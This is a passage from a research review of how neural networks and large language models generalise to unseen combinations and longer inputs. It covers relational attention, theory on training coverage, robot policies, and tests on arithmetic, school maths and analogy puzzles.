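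The module worked better when it reduced each object to one number instead of several. With two numbers, objects from the training range lay close to a line, but objects from outside that range fell away from the line, in regions where the comparing network had not been trained.

On the matrix puzzles of Barrett and colleagues, the module raised accuracy for values beyond the training range from the original model's 17.2% to only 25.9%. In the experiment with shapes, the image encoder had also trained on unlabelled images from the full range, so the experiment tested how well the model compared unfamiliar sizes, not how well it perceived them.

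Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, found that a bottleneck can also change how the encoder represents its inputs. They trained networks to judge how similar two shapes were in size and brightness. One network computed the distance between the encoder's codes for the two shapes, while the other compared the codes with an MLP. The first learned to represent size and brightness along separate, perpendicular directions, and it generalised sooner to values outside the training range. However, the task defined similarity as distance in size and brightness, so the first network had the operation it needed built in.

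### What the bottleneck leaves out

Nearly all these networks receive items that someone has already separated, so they do not have to perform the step that Kim and colleagues had found hardest for CNNs. Each character in the ESBN experiments came as its own image, and CoRelNet received the cells of its grid one by one. Webb and colleagues suggested adding visual attention to pick out the elements of a scene one at a time. Another option is slot attention, which divides the contents of an image among a fixed number of vectors, ideally one for each object. By 2023, researchers had combined this kind of object discovery with a relational bottleneck. The result still depends on correct separation, because a matrix that treats half of one object and half of another as a single item contains the wrong relations.

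The tasks are also small and need little sustained reasoning. An ESBN problem has at most nine images and one rule, and Webb and colleagues say they deliberately left out the complexity of the larger puzzle collections. None of the four tasks requires a network to use one conclusion as a premise for another. A network that has learned to place every item along a line can solve the ordering task in one step, without inferring that a precedes c from the facts that a precedes b and b precedes c.

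A network can apply the bottleneck more than once to compute relations between relations. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2023) presents an architecture that does this. Webb, Frankland and colleagues report that it outperformed both CoRelNet and transformers on tasks with relations between relations. The designer still fixes the number of levels of comparison.

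The most basic limit is that many tasks depend on the features the bottleneck discards. A network that receives only the relation matrix can detect that two animals are the same, but not whether they are dogs. Understanding a sentence requires both the meanings of its words and the relations between them. Altabaa and colleagues call such tasks partially relational, and handle them by running an Abstractor alongside an ordinary transformer encoder and letting the final stage use both. Webb, Frankland and colleagues suggest a bottleneck that lets some features through, since concrete content also influences human reasoning.

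### Relational attention in language models

*Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2024) puts both kinds of information into every layer. A transformer normally runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side. In this design, the Dual Attention Transformer, some heads retrieve features as usual and the others retrieve relations:

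Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (r(xᵢ, xⱼ)W + sⱼV).

The weights w select which items to attend to, r describes their relation to item i, and s is a symbol that identifies each one. W and V are learned matrices that convert r and s to a common format. An MLP then processes the output of both kinds of head. The design no longer has a strict bottleneck, because features still reach every later layer.

On web text, the original model with 350 million parameters had a perplexity of 16.09, compared with 16.94 for a standard transformer. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. The gain was smaller for larger models.

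Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026) tested the design more thoroughly in the BabyLM challenge, a competition for language models trained on small amounts of text. They trained models on 10 million words and tested them on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The best dual-attention model scored 70.7%, compared with 68.2% for the best standard transformer. The gains were largest for grammatical structure, such as agreement between subject and verb, and smaller for the meanings of words.

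Of the divisions of 12 heads that the researchers tried, an even split between relational and ordinary heads had the highest average accuracy, at 70.3%. Accuracy tended to fall as the relational share rose, possibly because each extra relational head replaced an ordinary one and the models lost features they needed.

Brasoveanu and colleagues also entered models trained on 100 million words. Their best model ranked sixth of 55, with an overall score of 43.9, compared with 40.7 for the official baseline, a version of GPT-2. It had about three times as many parameters as the baseline and a different training method, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of relational attention. The comparison at 10 million words is better controlled because the models had the same depth, width and number of heads, though they differed in their nonlinear functions and starting weights. The test also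 doesn't withhold particular words or constructions from training. The test shows that relational heads help a model learn somewhat more grammar from limited text, a much weaker result than the ESBN's success with unfamiliar characters.

### TPR-Attention and features that interact

An inner product describes how two whole codes match, but a task may require a network to change one feature of an object and leave the others alone. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) presents an attention mechanism designed for this. It works on tensor product representations, in which colour and shape are roles and values such as yellow and triangle are fillers. To find the shape of the yellow object, the mechanism first weights each object by how well its colour matches yellow. It then unbinds the shape role from the weighted sum, applies a learned transformation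 to the result and binds it to a role in the output.

In the test, a model receives two objects and an instruction. If the instruction is "colour", the model has to output the first object with the colour of the second. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz held out three sets of combinations in turn: red squares, squares on the right-hand side, and large objects on the right-hand side. They compared one layer of TPR-Attention with one layer of ordinary attention and a one-layer residual network, over five runs each. TPR-Attention had the lowest error on all three sets, both with four heads and with eight.

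It also did better when features interacted. In this version, each object has an extra component that depends on two features together, so changing the colour also changes this component. Earlier work had found that models fail to generalise in such cases even when they represent each feature separately.

The researchers report the results as loss curves, which show that TPR-Attention came closer to the right output but not how often it was right. They also supplied the roles and fillers by hand. The task is to remove one binding and add another, and the mechanism already contains both operations. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz note that the advantage may not persist when several layers are stacked.

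One of the interaction tests is also impossible to solve fully. The extra component for shape and colour comes from a table of random numbers, with separate entries for each combination. If red squares never occur in training, a model never sees their entries and cannot infer them from those for red circles and blue squares. When the output has to be a red square, the model can get the colour and shape right but can only guess the extra component.

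## Since 2023: how many combinations a model must see to handle the rest

When outputs follow a regular pattern rather than being random, a small share of the combinations can determine the rest. Since 2023, researchers have proved when this happens and measured how many combinations trained networks need in practice.

### Nineteen pairs out of a hundred

Take the grid of 10 shapes and 10 colours again, and suppose the right output for each pair is a number. In the simplest case it is a shape term plus a colour term:

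f(shape, colour) = a(shape) + b(colour).

If a red circle gives 5, a red square 8 and a blue circle 3, then replacing a circle with a square adds 3, so a blue square must give 6.

The formula has 20 terms but only 19 free quantities, because adding 1 to every shape term and subtracting 1 from every colour term leaves all the outputs unchanged. Nineteen training pairs are therefore enough to determine all 100 outputs, as long as the pairs are connected. If each shape and each colour is drawn as a dot, and each training pair as a line between two dots, the pairs are connected when the lines lead from any dot to any other. The ten red pairs and the nine remaining circle pairs are connected, so they determine the output for any other pair. For example, the output for a green star is the output for a red star plus that for a green circle, minus that for a red circle.

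Even 50 pairs can fail to determine the rest if they are not connected. Suppose five shapes occur only with five of the colours, and the other five shapes only with the other five colours. Adding 1 to the shape terms in one half and subtracting 1 from the colour terms in the same half leaves all 50 training outputs unchanged but changes the other 50 outputs.

The number of pairs a learner needs to see depends on what it can assume about how the parts interact. If shape and colour interact freely, each pair has its own output and the learner needs to see all 100. If the two terms are positive and multiply, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so 19 pairs are enough again. A sum of two such products falls in between, with 36 free quantities.

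### Conditions that guarantee success

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* extends the additive case to other ways of combining parts. It writes the output as

f(z₁, z₂, …) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂), …),

where each z describes one component, each φ turns that description into an intermediate result, and C combines the results. For a picture of two objects, φ₁ and φ₂ could draw the objects separately and C could lay one drawing over the other. The main theorem shows that a model which matches the true process perfectly on the training distribution also matches it on every new combination, under these assumptions:

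- The model has the same C as the true process, so it only has to learn the φ functions, and all the functions are smooth.
- Every value of every component occurs in training.
- The training combinations vary enough to reveal each φ completely.
- The model's φ functions agree with the true ones for at least one training input.

The third assumption matters when one object can hide another. Each part of an object has to be visible in at least some training images. If two objects always overlap in the same way, the hidden part of the rear one never appears, and no model could learn to draw it.

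The experiments used 100,000 training images, each showing two simple shapes. Five numbers described each shape's position, type, size and colour, and the model had to draw the picture from these numbers. In every training image, at least one of the two shapes was in a standard configuration. A model with the right C had an R² of 0.96 on familiar kinds of image and 0.95 over all combinations. An ordinary network of the same size scored 0.95 on familiar kinds and −0.50 over all combinations. A negative R² means it did worse than always drawing the average image.

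When some positions never occurred in training, the model with the right C failed at exactly those positions. But it generalised well in a version with transparency, which violated the third assumption, so the conditions are sufficient but not all necessary. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a necessary and sufficient condition. It requires the structure of the network's computation to match the structure of the task. It also sets requirements for the training data and for how training limits the network's representations.

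The assumption that C is known is strong. It is reasonable for objects in a scene or instruments in a recording, but a language learner has to discover how word meanings combine. The model also received the description of each object, which a camera does not provide.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, removed the need for those descriptions. Their model is an autoencoder that reconstructs each image as a sum of separate images, one for each block of numbers in its compressed code. They prove that if real images also have this additive form and the model reconstructs the training images perfectly, each block represents one object. The model can then draw the object states that occurred in training in any combination.

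The proof assumes that the images depend on the objects in a sufficiently nonlinear way and that each part of the model gives different images for different inputs. The training combinations must also form a single region, with a continuous path between any two. Otherwise, the model could use the same block for the left-hand object in one region and the right-hand object in another.

In one experiment, two balls moved up and down, but the training images never showed both in the upper half. The additive model could draw both there, while an ordinary decoder could not. On these new images, the correlation between each model's internal values and the true heights averaged 0.90 for the additive model and 0.74 for the ordinary one. However, because the additive model sums images, it cannot show one ball hiding another, and the theory requires a fixed number of objects that look different from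 one another.

### Kernel theory: what a network does with an unseen pair

These proofs apply to models whose designers built in the right way to combine parts. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) dropped this restriction and studied kernel models, which Xu and colleagues had used to analyse very wide networks. They assumed that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

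With two components, a short calculation gives their main result. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples. Let this similarity be k₀ when two inputs share nothing and k₁ when they share one component. No training example shares both components with an unseen pair, so

f(shape, colour) = k₀W + (k₁ − k₀)(W_shape + W_colour).

Here W is the sum of all the training examples' weights, W_shape is the sum for examples with the same shape, and W_colour is the sum for those with the same colour. For any unseen pair, the prediction is a constant plus a shape term plus a colour term. The model can still fit any outputs on the training pairs, because it can also learn a separate value for each pair it has seen.

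Such a model can therefore learn an order, since it can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other, but it cannot extend an arbitrary division of items into two classes to pairs it has not seen. Suppose A and B belong to one class, D and E to the other, and training contained none of the pairs AB, DE, AE and DB. Because the model is additive, f(A, B) + f(D, E) must equal f(A, E) + f(D, B). If "same class" requires a higher output than "different", the model cannot correctly answer "same class" for AB and DE and "different" for AE and DB.

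With three components, the model can also use any pairs of components it has seen together. This lets it solve some tasks in which one component, the context, determines which of the other two matters. But it may learn a shortcut instead. In the hardest version of one such task, the context alone predicted the answer for two-thirds of the training examples. Many kernel models relied on the context alone and got every test case wrong.

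Even on additive tasks, having enough information does not ensure a correct answer. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, a model adds two numbers between −4 and 4, each represented as an arbitrary symbol. Training includes only the pairs that contain a zero. There are 17 of these, and they are connected, so they are exactly enough to fix all 81 sums. The model nevertheless predicts m × (v₁ + v₂) for unseen pairs, where

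m = pS ÷ (1 + (p − 2)S).

The number p counts the values that appear with every partner in training, here only zero, so p = 1. S is the share of the representation devoted to each of the two components. If S is 0.4, the remaining 0.2 represents the specific pair, and m is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds. The model then predicts about 4.7 for 3 + 4 instead of 7. With p = 5 and the same S, m rises to 0.91. Training spreads the explanation of each output across the whole representation, including the part specific to each pair, which is useless for new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this memorisation leak.

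Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same pattern in CNNs, residual networks and vision transformers that added values represented by images. The predictions for new pairs were too close to zero by a roughly constant factor, and larger training sets reduced the shortfall. Placing two digits further apart also helped CNNs, probably because the networks then represented the digits more separately. The theory does not cover networks that substantially change their representations during training, and Lippl and Stachenfeld accept that such networks could overcome its limits.

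### More images or more combinations?

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) measures how many combinations of attributes an image network must see in training to handle the rest. Two attributes, such as shape and colour, each had n values, and each value appeared in training with only k values of the other attribute. A ResNet-50 then had to name both values in images of the remaining combinations.

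When there were three digits and three colours, and each digit appeared in only two of the colours during training, the network was almost perfect on familiar combinations. But its accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78% when they appeared in the third colour, which left it below what guessing among three digits would achieve. Each colour had been missing one digit in training, and the test used exactly those missing pairs, so the network had probably learned to use colour as a clue to the digit.

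Uselis and colleagues also increased the number of images fourfold without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This was an especially hard case because each value had only one partner. If every circle is red and every square is blue, a network can name the shape from the colour alone, and more red circles and blue squares won't correct it. The experiment confirms that repeating the same combinations cannot replace adding new ones, but more images might still help when the combinations are connected.

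Adding combinations worked much better.

| Share of combinations in training | Typical accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Chance |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

At high coverage, the internal representations also changed, so that the features for a red square were close to the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if this holds exactly, and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, seeing each value with two partners in training is enough to classify every other combination. For ten values of each attribute, that means 20 pairs, one more than the minimum in the additive example. The pairs must also be connected, which having two partners per value doesn't guarantee, since five separate two-by-two blocks would meet that condition.

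Their networks thus needed most of the combinations to learn an additive representation, even though a fifth would have been enough once they had one. Pretraining closed only part of this gap. With two partners per value and features from CLIP or DINOv2 (another large vision model), they reached over 90% for some attributes but much less for others. The results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each model.

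*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) is more positive about ordinary networks. Each task combines several modules from a larger set. In the main version, a module is a grid of weights, and adding the chosen grids gives a small network. An MLP receives an input and a description of the task, and must reproduce that network's output. The researchers withheld between 12.5% and 99.9% of the tasks from training.

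Generalisation improved as the family of tasks grew and, with enough data, as the MLP grew. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, the score on new tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six ways of describing a task, one of which gave only examples of its inputs and outputs. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that an MLP can represent the general solution with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but they do not prove that gradient descent will find it.

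Even at scale, performance fell if the training tasks never included a module, combined one group of modules only with each other, or rarely included some modules. The data also came from a process that adds modules together before a nonlinear step, so the interactions were limited by design.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if the percentage of combinations a model must see falls as the number of possible combinations grows. An additive grid with ten values per attribute needs 19 of its 100 pairs, or 19%, while one with 100 values needs 199 of 10,000, or 2%. A network needs more than this, but the same trend may hold. The robot experiments in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) fit this explanation. Robots learned to follow commands that combined a verb, an adjective and a noun, and always trained on a third of the combinations.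 With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, they trained on 60 combinations and succeeded on 85.1% of the untrained commands. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, they trained on 16 and succeeded on 29%.

### Robots that match the colours

*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) studied large pretrained models that control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The task was to pick up one of four coloured cubes and put it on one of four coloured plates. The training data had 50 demonstrations of each of the four combinations in which the colours matched, and none of the other 12. After standard training that updated the whole network, three models succeeded in 98.8% to 100% of attempts at the demonstrated combinations but in only 1.1% to 8.4% of attempts at the others. LoRA, another standard method, trains a small set of added weights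 in the part of the model that processes images and text. With LoRA, one model succeeded in 46.3% of attempts at the new combinations, but the other two succeeded in at most 2.6%.

In these demonstrations, the plate named in the instruction always matched the cube, so a model could learn either "put it on the plate named in the instruction" or "put it on the plate that matches the cube". The models evidently learned to rely on what they saw. When told to put a blue cube on a green plate, a real robot picked up the right cube but put it on the blue plate.

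Yang and colleagues' method, CRAFT, adds the missing information through training. It keeps the camera image from a demonstration but changes the instruction to a combination that was never demonstrated. Nobody has recorded the right action for this pair, but other demonstrations show the skill the robot needs, such as placing something on the green plate. CRAFT takes the network's representation of the skill from the altered instruction, combines it with the view from one of those demonstrations, and trains the network to produce the action recorded there.

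This raised success on the 12 undemonstrated combinations to between 64.3% and 84.2%. On the real robot, it raised successes from 9 to 43 out of 60. A task with a third step, pressing a coloured button, was harder. Its success rate on new combinations was at most 1.1% with standard training of the whole network, at most 15.4% with LoRA, and between 31.9% and 62.6% with CRAFT.

The robots had no demonstrations of the new combinations, but CRAFT used instructions for them during training. It also assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that the current action doesn't depend on later steps. These assumptions build in a form of independence between the parts that a model could not learn from the four matching pairs.

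### Inferring an order from neighbouring pairs

An order can also be laid out as a grid of pairs, with the same items along both sides. In a transitive inference task, a learner learns that A comes before B, B before C and so on, and then has to compare items that never appeared together in training, such as B and E. Training on neighbouring pairs is enough if the learner gives each item a rank, but a learner that memorises each pair separately fits the training data just as well.

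*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same small transformer can do either. The experiments used seven images of written characters. In one version, the order of the images stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. The network trained only on pairs of neighbouring items, but it learned something like a rank for each item and compared distant items correctly more often than chance. Its accuracy rose with the distance between items, as it does in people and animals.

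In the other version, every problem had a new order, and the input listed all the neighbouring pairs, followed by a question about one of them. The network learned to find the matching pair in the list and copy its answer. This worked perfectly for neighbours, but for distant pairs the network did no better than chance unless one of the items was at an end of the order. Pairs with an end item don't require transitive inference, because that item always comes first or always comes last in the list.

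When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in training, the network learned to infer the order from the list. A network trained only on linear regression, in which each problem gives examples of inputs multiplied by a new set of weights, could also infer the order. This training probably led the network to place items along a line. Large language models also made more transitive inferences when prompted to imagine the items on a line than when prompted to imagine a circle.

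Real-world orderings often have exceptions. In poker, one starting hand can be favoured over a second, and the second over a third, while the third is favoured over the first. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) adds one exception to a transitive inference task. For example, training might include all the neighbouring pairs from A to G, plus a pair in which E comes before C. This makes a loop of C, D and E, but B should still come before F.

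They prove that a kernel model gives each item a rank r. For a new pair, its output is the difference in rank, rⱼ − rₖ. For a training pair, it is

m × y + (1 − m) × (rⱼ − rₖ), with m = α ÷ (α + 1/c).

Here y is the correct answer, 1 or −1, and c is larger when training penalises large weights less. The number α measures how much the representation mixes the two items together. If α is 0, so is m, and the model uses only ranks. It generalises correctly but cannot store the exception, so it gives C, D and E the same rank. If α is 1, the model is a lookup table and cannot answer questions about new pairs.

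Values in between sometimes let a model both generalise correctly and store the exception. The exception distorts the ranks, which typically run backwards inside the loop. In some settings, the distortion is large enough to put F ahead of B. Language models that Cheng and Lippl trained further on ordered relations made the same kind of mistake, though they mostly followed the transitive rule. A representation that works on a perfectly regular task may therefore fail after a single exception.

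### When the number of objects changes

All these results fix the number of parts in advance. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, asked what can be inferred from data on some scenes about a scene with different objects. A structural causal model calculates each variable from its causes and some random noise. Their relational version uses one function for each type of variable and applies it to every object of that type, much as a graph network does, so the same model can describe scenes with any number of objects.

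In their example, a car brakes if any traffic signal that controls it shows "walk" to pedestrians, or if any pedestrian in its path is crossing. Random noise reverses the result 20% of the time. If at most one signal controls each car in the training scenes, changing "any signal" to "an odd number of signals" in the rule gives exactly the same data. But if two signals control a car, both show "walk", and nobody is crossing, the probability of braking is 80% under the original rule and 20% under the changed one.

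Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that this problem is general. Without further assumptions, data from any set of scenes fit two models that disagree about an unseen arrangement. Sharing one function across objects therefore doesn't determine the answer for more objects than the training scenes contain. Graph networks give an answer because their designers choose how to combine the inputs, such as by taking a sum or a minimum, and the answer's accuracy depends on that choice.

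The researchers then show which assumptions are enough. We must know which variables affect which others, and the variable in question must share no hidden common cause with other variables. We can then work out how a car responds in a new scene if some car in the training scenes has faced the same range of inputs. Knowing the combining rule relaxes this requirement. If a car responds only to whether any signal shows "walk", two signals reduce to a single yes or no, which training has covered.

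Predicting the effects of an intervention, such as a police officer sending a pedestrian across the road, poses a further difficulty. Traffic signals influence both pedestrians and cars, so when people cross, cars may brake partly because of the signal. Even in a familiar scene, the model has to separate the signal's effect on the cars from the pedestrian's.

In simulations with 10,000 observations from each training scene, Ejaz and Bareinboim's networks estimated such effects accurately for cars with no more related signals or pedestrians than in training. The networks' error was often about 100 times smaller than that of methods that ignored either the relations or the causes. The networks failed on a car with two signals when the training scene had at most one signal per car, but succeeded once the researchers added a second training scene that filled the gap.

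## Since 2023: large language models tested on unfamiliar problems

Ejaz and Bareinboim knew exactly which traffic scenes their networks had trained on, but the text used to train a large language model is vast and mostly undisclosed. People outside the company that built the model can therefore seldom tell whether a problem lies outside the support of the training data. The model may answer correctly because it memorized a web page containing the answer, or fail only because the problem is hard.

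A common workaround is to test models on material published after their stated cutoff, the date when their training data end. *InquiTree* (2026) does this with AI agents that work on research questions taken from published papers. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers from after its cutoff. This is weak evidence, since there were only 30 papers and the later ones may have been harder for other reasons. Other researchers have altered familiar problems, trained small models on data they control, used problems that nobody had solved, or removed all text written after a certain year from the training data.

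### Multiplication and logic puzzles

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on three problems that can be solved by a fixed method and made arbitrarily large. The first was multiplication. The second was Einstein's puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in each of several houses, which pet they keep and so on. The third was to pick numbers from a list so that their total was as high as possible, without picking any two that were next to each other in the list.

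GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, but its accuracy on all three tasks fell to almost zero as the problems grew. To test whether a lack of practice was the cause, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, including three digits by three but not three by four. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but still failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step did not help, and neither did training it long after its accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 in one run.

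Dziri and colleagues proposed that the models match parts of a problem to similar parts in their training data instead of learning the method. They predicted which shortcuts a model would find by calculating the relative information gain,

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) ÷ H(Y),

where Y is one part of the answer, X is one part of the question, and H measures uncertainty. The result is 1 if X alone determines Y. The last digit of a product, for instance, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers: if they end in 7 and 8, the product ends in 6. A model can get this digit right without doing the rest of the multiplication, and the models did learn this shortcut and several others.

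The second part of their explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the answer, a 100-step solution is right only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, so models that check their work can do better.

Later models do much better on the same kinds of problem. In late 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng told the University of Waterloo that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, struggled mainly beyond nine digits. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their multiplications right, including five attempts at 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had passed that last item in May 2025, because a rounding error had made the test's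 reference answer wrong.

Much of the improvement depends on written reasoning, which had also helped on SCAN when least-to-most prompting split commands into parts. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models can solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but even the most capable models can't solve five-digit ones without writing steps.

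The errors of some small models suggest that they calculate parts of the answer separately. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, asking for the answer alone. Qwen3.5-2B, which has two billion parameters, was right 56.4% of the time, and its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Whether the tens digit is odd or even depends on the last two digits of both numbers, so the model was doing more than reading off a last digit. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, which were right less than 30% of the time.

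Scores on logic puzzles have improved similarly. On *ZebraLogic* (2025), a collection of puzzles like Einstein's, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model without extended reasoning, solving 36.2% overall and 1% of the largest. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* leaderboard lists a later reasoning model, Qwen3 VL, at 97.3%. *PENCIL* (2025) describes a transformer with only 25 million parameters that solves the five-house puzzle 97% of the time, using a rule that deletes intermediate steps once they are no longer needed. However, it had trained on 10,000 puzzles of that size, so this was interpolation.

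The failures of 2023 were therefore not permanent limits of transformers. But the later successes do not prove that the newer models extrapolate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many long multiplications and logic puzzles were in their training data.

### Altered school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that models had memorised GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. They turned 100 of the questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions were in the training data.

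Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses to the questions that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. For several models, it barely recovered even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause. They concluded that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

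The first result was less solid than it looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) pointed out that a model's results on 50 versions of one question are not independent, since a model that does badly on one version will probably do badly on the others too. They retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for this, and only eight showed a significant change.

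The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. Długosz and colleagues measured a question's numerical load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. For 44, 58 and 5, this gives 1.64 + 1.76 + 0.70 = 4.1. When they controlled for this load, the effect was no longer statistically significant in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also disappeared under each of four other prompt formats, two of which let the model write a program to do the arithmetic.

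Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses or the OpenAI models, so the kiwi result still stands. It resembles the behaviour of the robots that put a blue cube on a blue plate whatever the instruction was. Nearly every number in a school problem affects the answer, so a model that learns to use every number will do well on ordinary exercises. Adding a clause with an irrelevant number shows whether a model has this habit or understands the question, and these models, all from 2024 or earlier, had evidently learned the habit. This specific bias does not show that a model cannot reason at all.

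### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

A similar question was central to a dispute over analogies. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, who had designed the ESBN, and the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on letter puzzles. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", for example, what should "i j k l" change to? The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward by one. They also gave GPT-3 matrix puzzles written in digits and analogies between words and between stories. It matched or beat university students on most of these problems.

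Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that the ordinary alphabet is very common in the training data. They reordered the letters or replaced them with symbols, and stated the new order in each problem. Anyone who understands what "next" means in a sequence can apply it to any order. People's accuracy stayed high, but the accuracy of three GPT models fell sharply.

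Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems test counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to find each letter's place in an unfamiliar list and count from there. Language models of the time counted badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the rule and that applying it was the harder part. But people needed no such help, so the result is stronger evidence about GPT-4 with a code interpreter than about the network alone. The original claim was also about GPT-3, and a result with GPT-4 cannot show what GPT-3 had learned.

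### Small models with known training data

Researchers who train a model from scratch can know for certain what is new to it. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to change strings of letters in two steps and write down the intermediate result. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other shifts every letter one or more places along the string, and letters that drop off one end return at the other.

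The models made no errors on chains of operations they had trained on. But when a model had trained on three of the four possible two-step chains, it almost never got the fourth right, although it had trained on both operations. Models also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training. A very small amount of further training on the new kind of problem restored accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training distribution and breaks down outside it.

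The experiment shows that writing out steps is not enough to produce compositional generalisation. It is much less informative about large language models, because it used only three chains, while those models train on an enormous variety of procedures. Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary networks handled new combinations better as the family of tasks grew.

A small model can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with extrapolation. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes transformers with two to 12 layers that scored under 1% on four-digit multiplication after standard training on that task. Each middle digit of the answer depends on several products of digits and on carried digits, so the network has to store earlier results and retrieve them later, and gradient descent found a solution that didn't do this. When the researchers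 also trained a model to predict the running total, it learned to multiply. Unless experimenters test a model on the problem sizes it was trained on, they could easily mistake a failure to learn for a failure to extrapolate.

### Adding longer numbers

Studies of addition have best explained why transformers fail on longer inputs and how to prevent it. Each digit of a sum depends on the two digits in the same column and a carry, so the network has to line up the columns. A transformer normally receives a code for each digit's position in the whole text, so the units digits of the two numbers have unrelated codes, and the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. Training also never adjusts the codes for positions beyond the training length, which is the problem Marcus found with the fourth digit.

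Sean McLeish and colleagues, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), changed the codes that mark each digit's position. They wrote numbers backwards, with the units first, and gave each digit a learned code for its column, so that digits to be added together share a code. They also numbered the columns from a random starting value in each training example. If the numbering starts at 60, a 20-digit number uses codes 60 to 79. The network therefore trains on the codes for high columns without receiving numbers long enough to have those columns. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy.

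A designer had turned much of the extrapolation into interpolation, as with Faber and Wattenhofer's status registers. Training included every code the network needs for a 100-digit sum, and every column requires the same operation. The remedy depends on knowing that columns matter in addition, so it doesn't apply to problems whose structure nobody has worked out.

Nayoung Lee and colleagues used a more general method in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025). A trained model answers problems slightly longer than those it has practised on, a filter removes answers that are probably wrong, and the model then trains on the rest. By repeating these steps, they extended a model's addition from 10-digit to 100-digit numbers without supplying correct answers for the longer sums. Each round requires only a little extrapolation, and the model's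 own answers then extend the range of its training data for the next round. The method works as long as most of the answers that pass the filter are right.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

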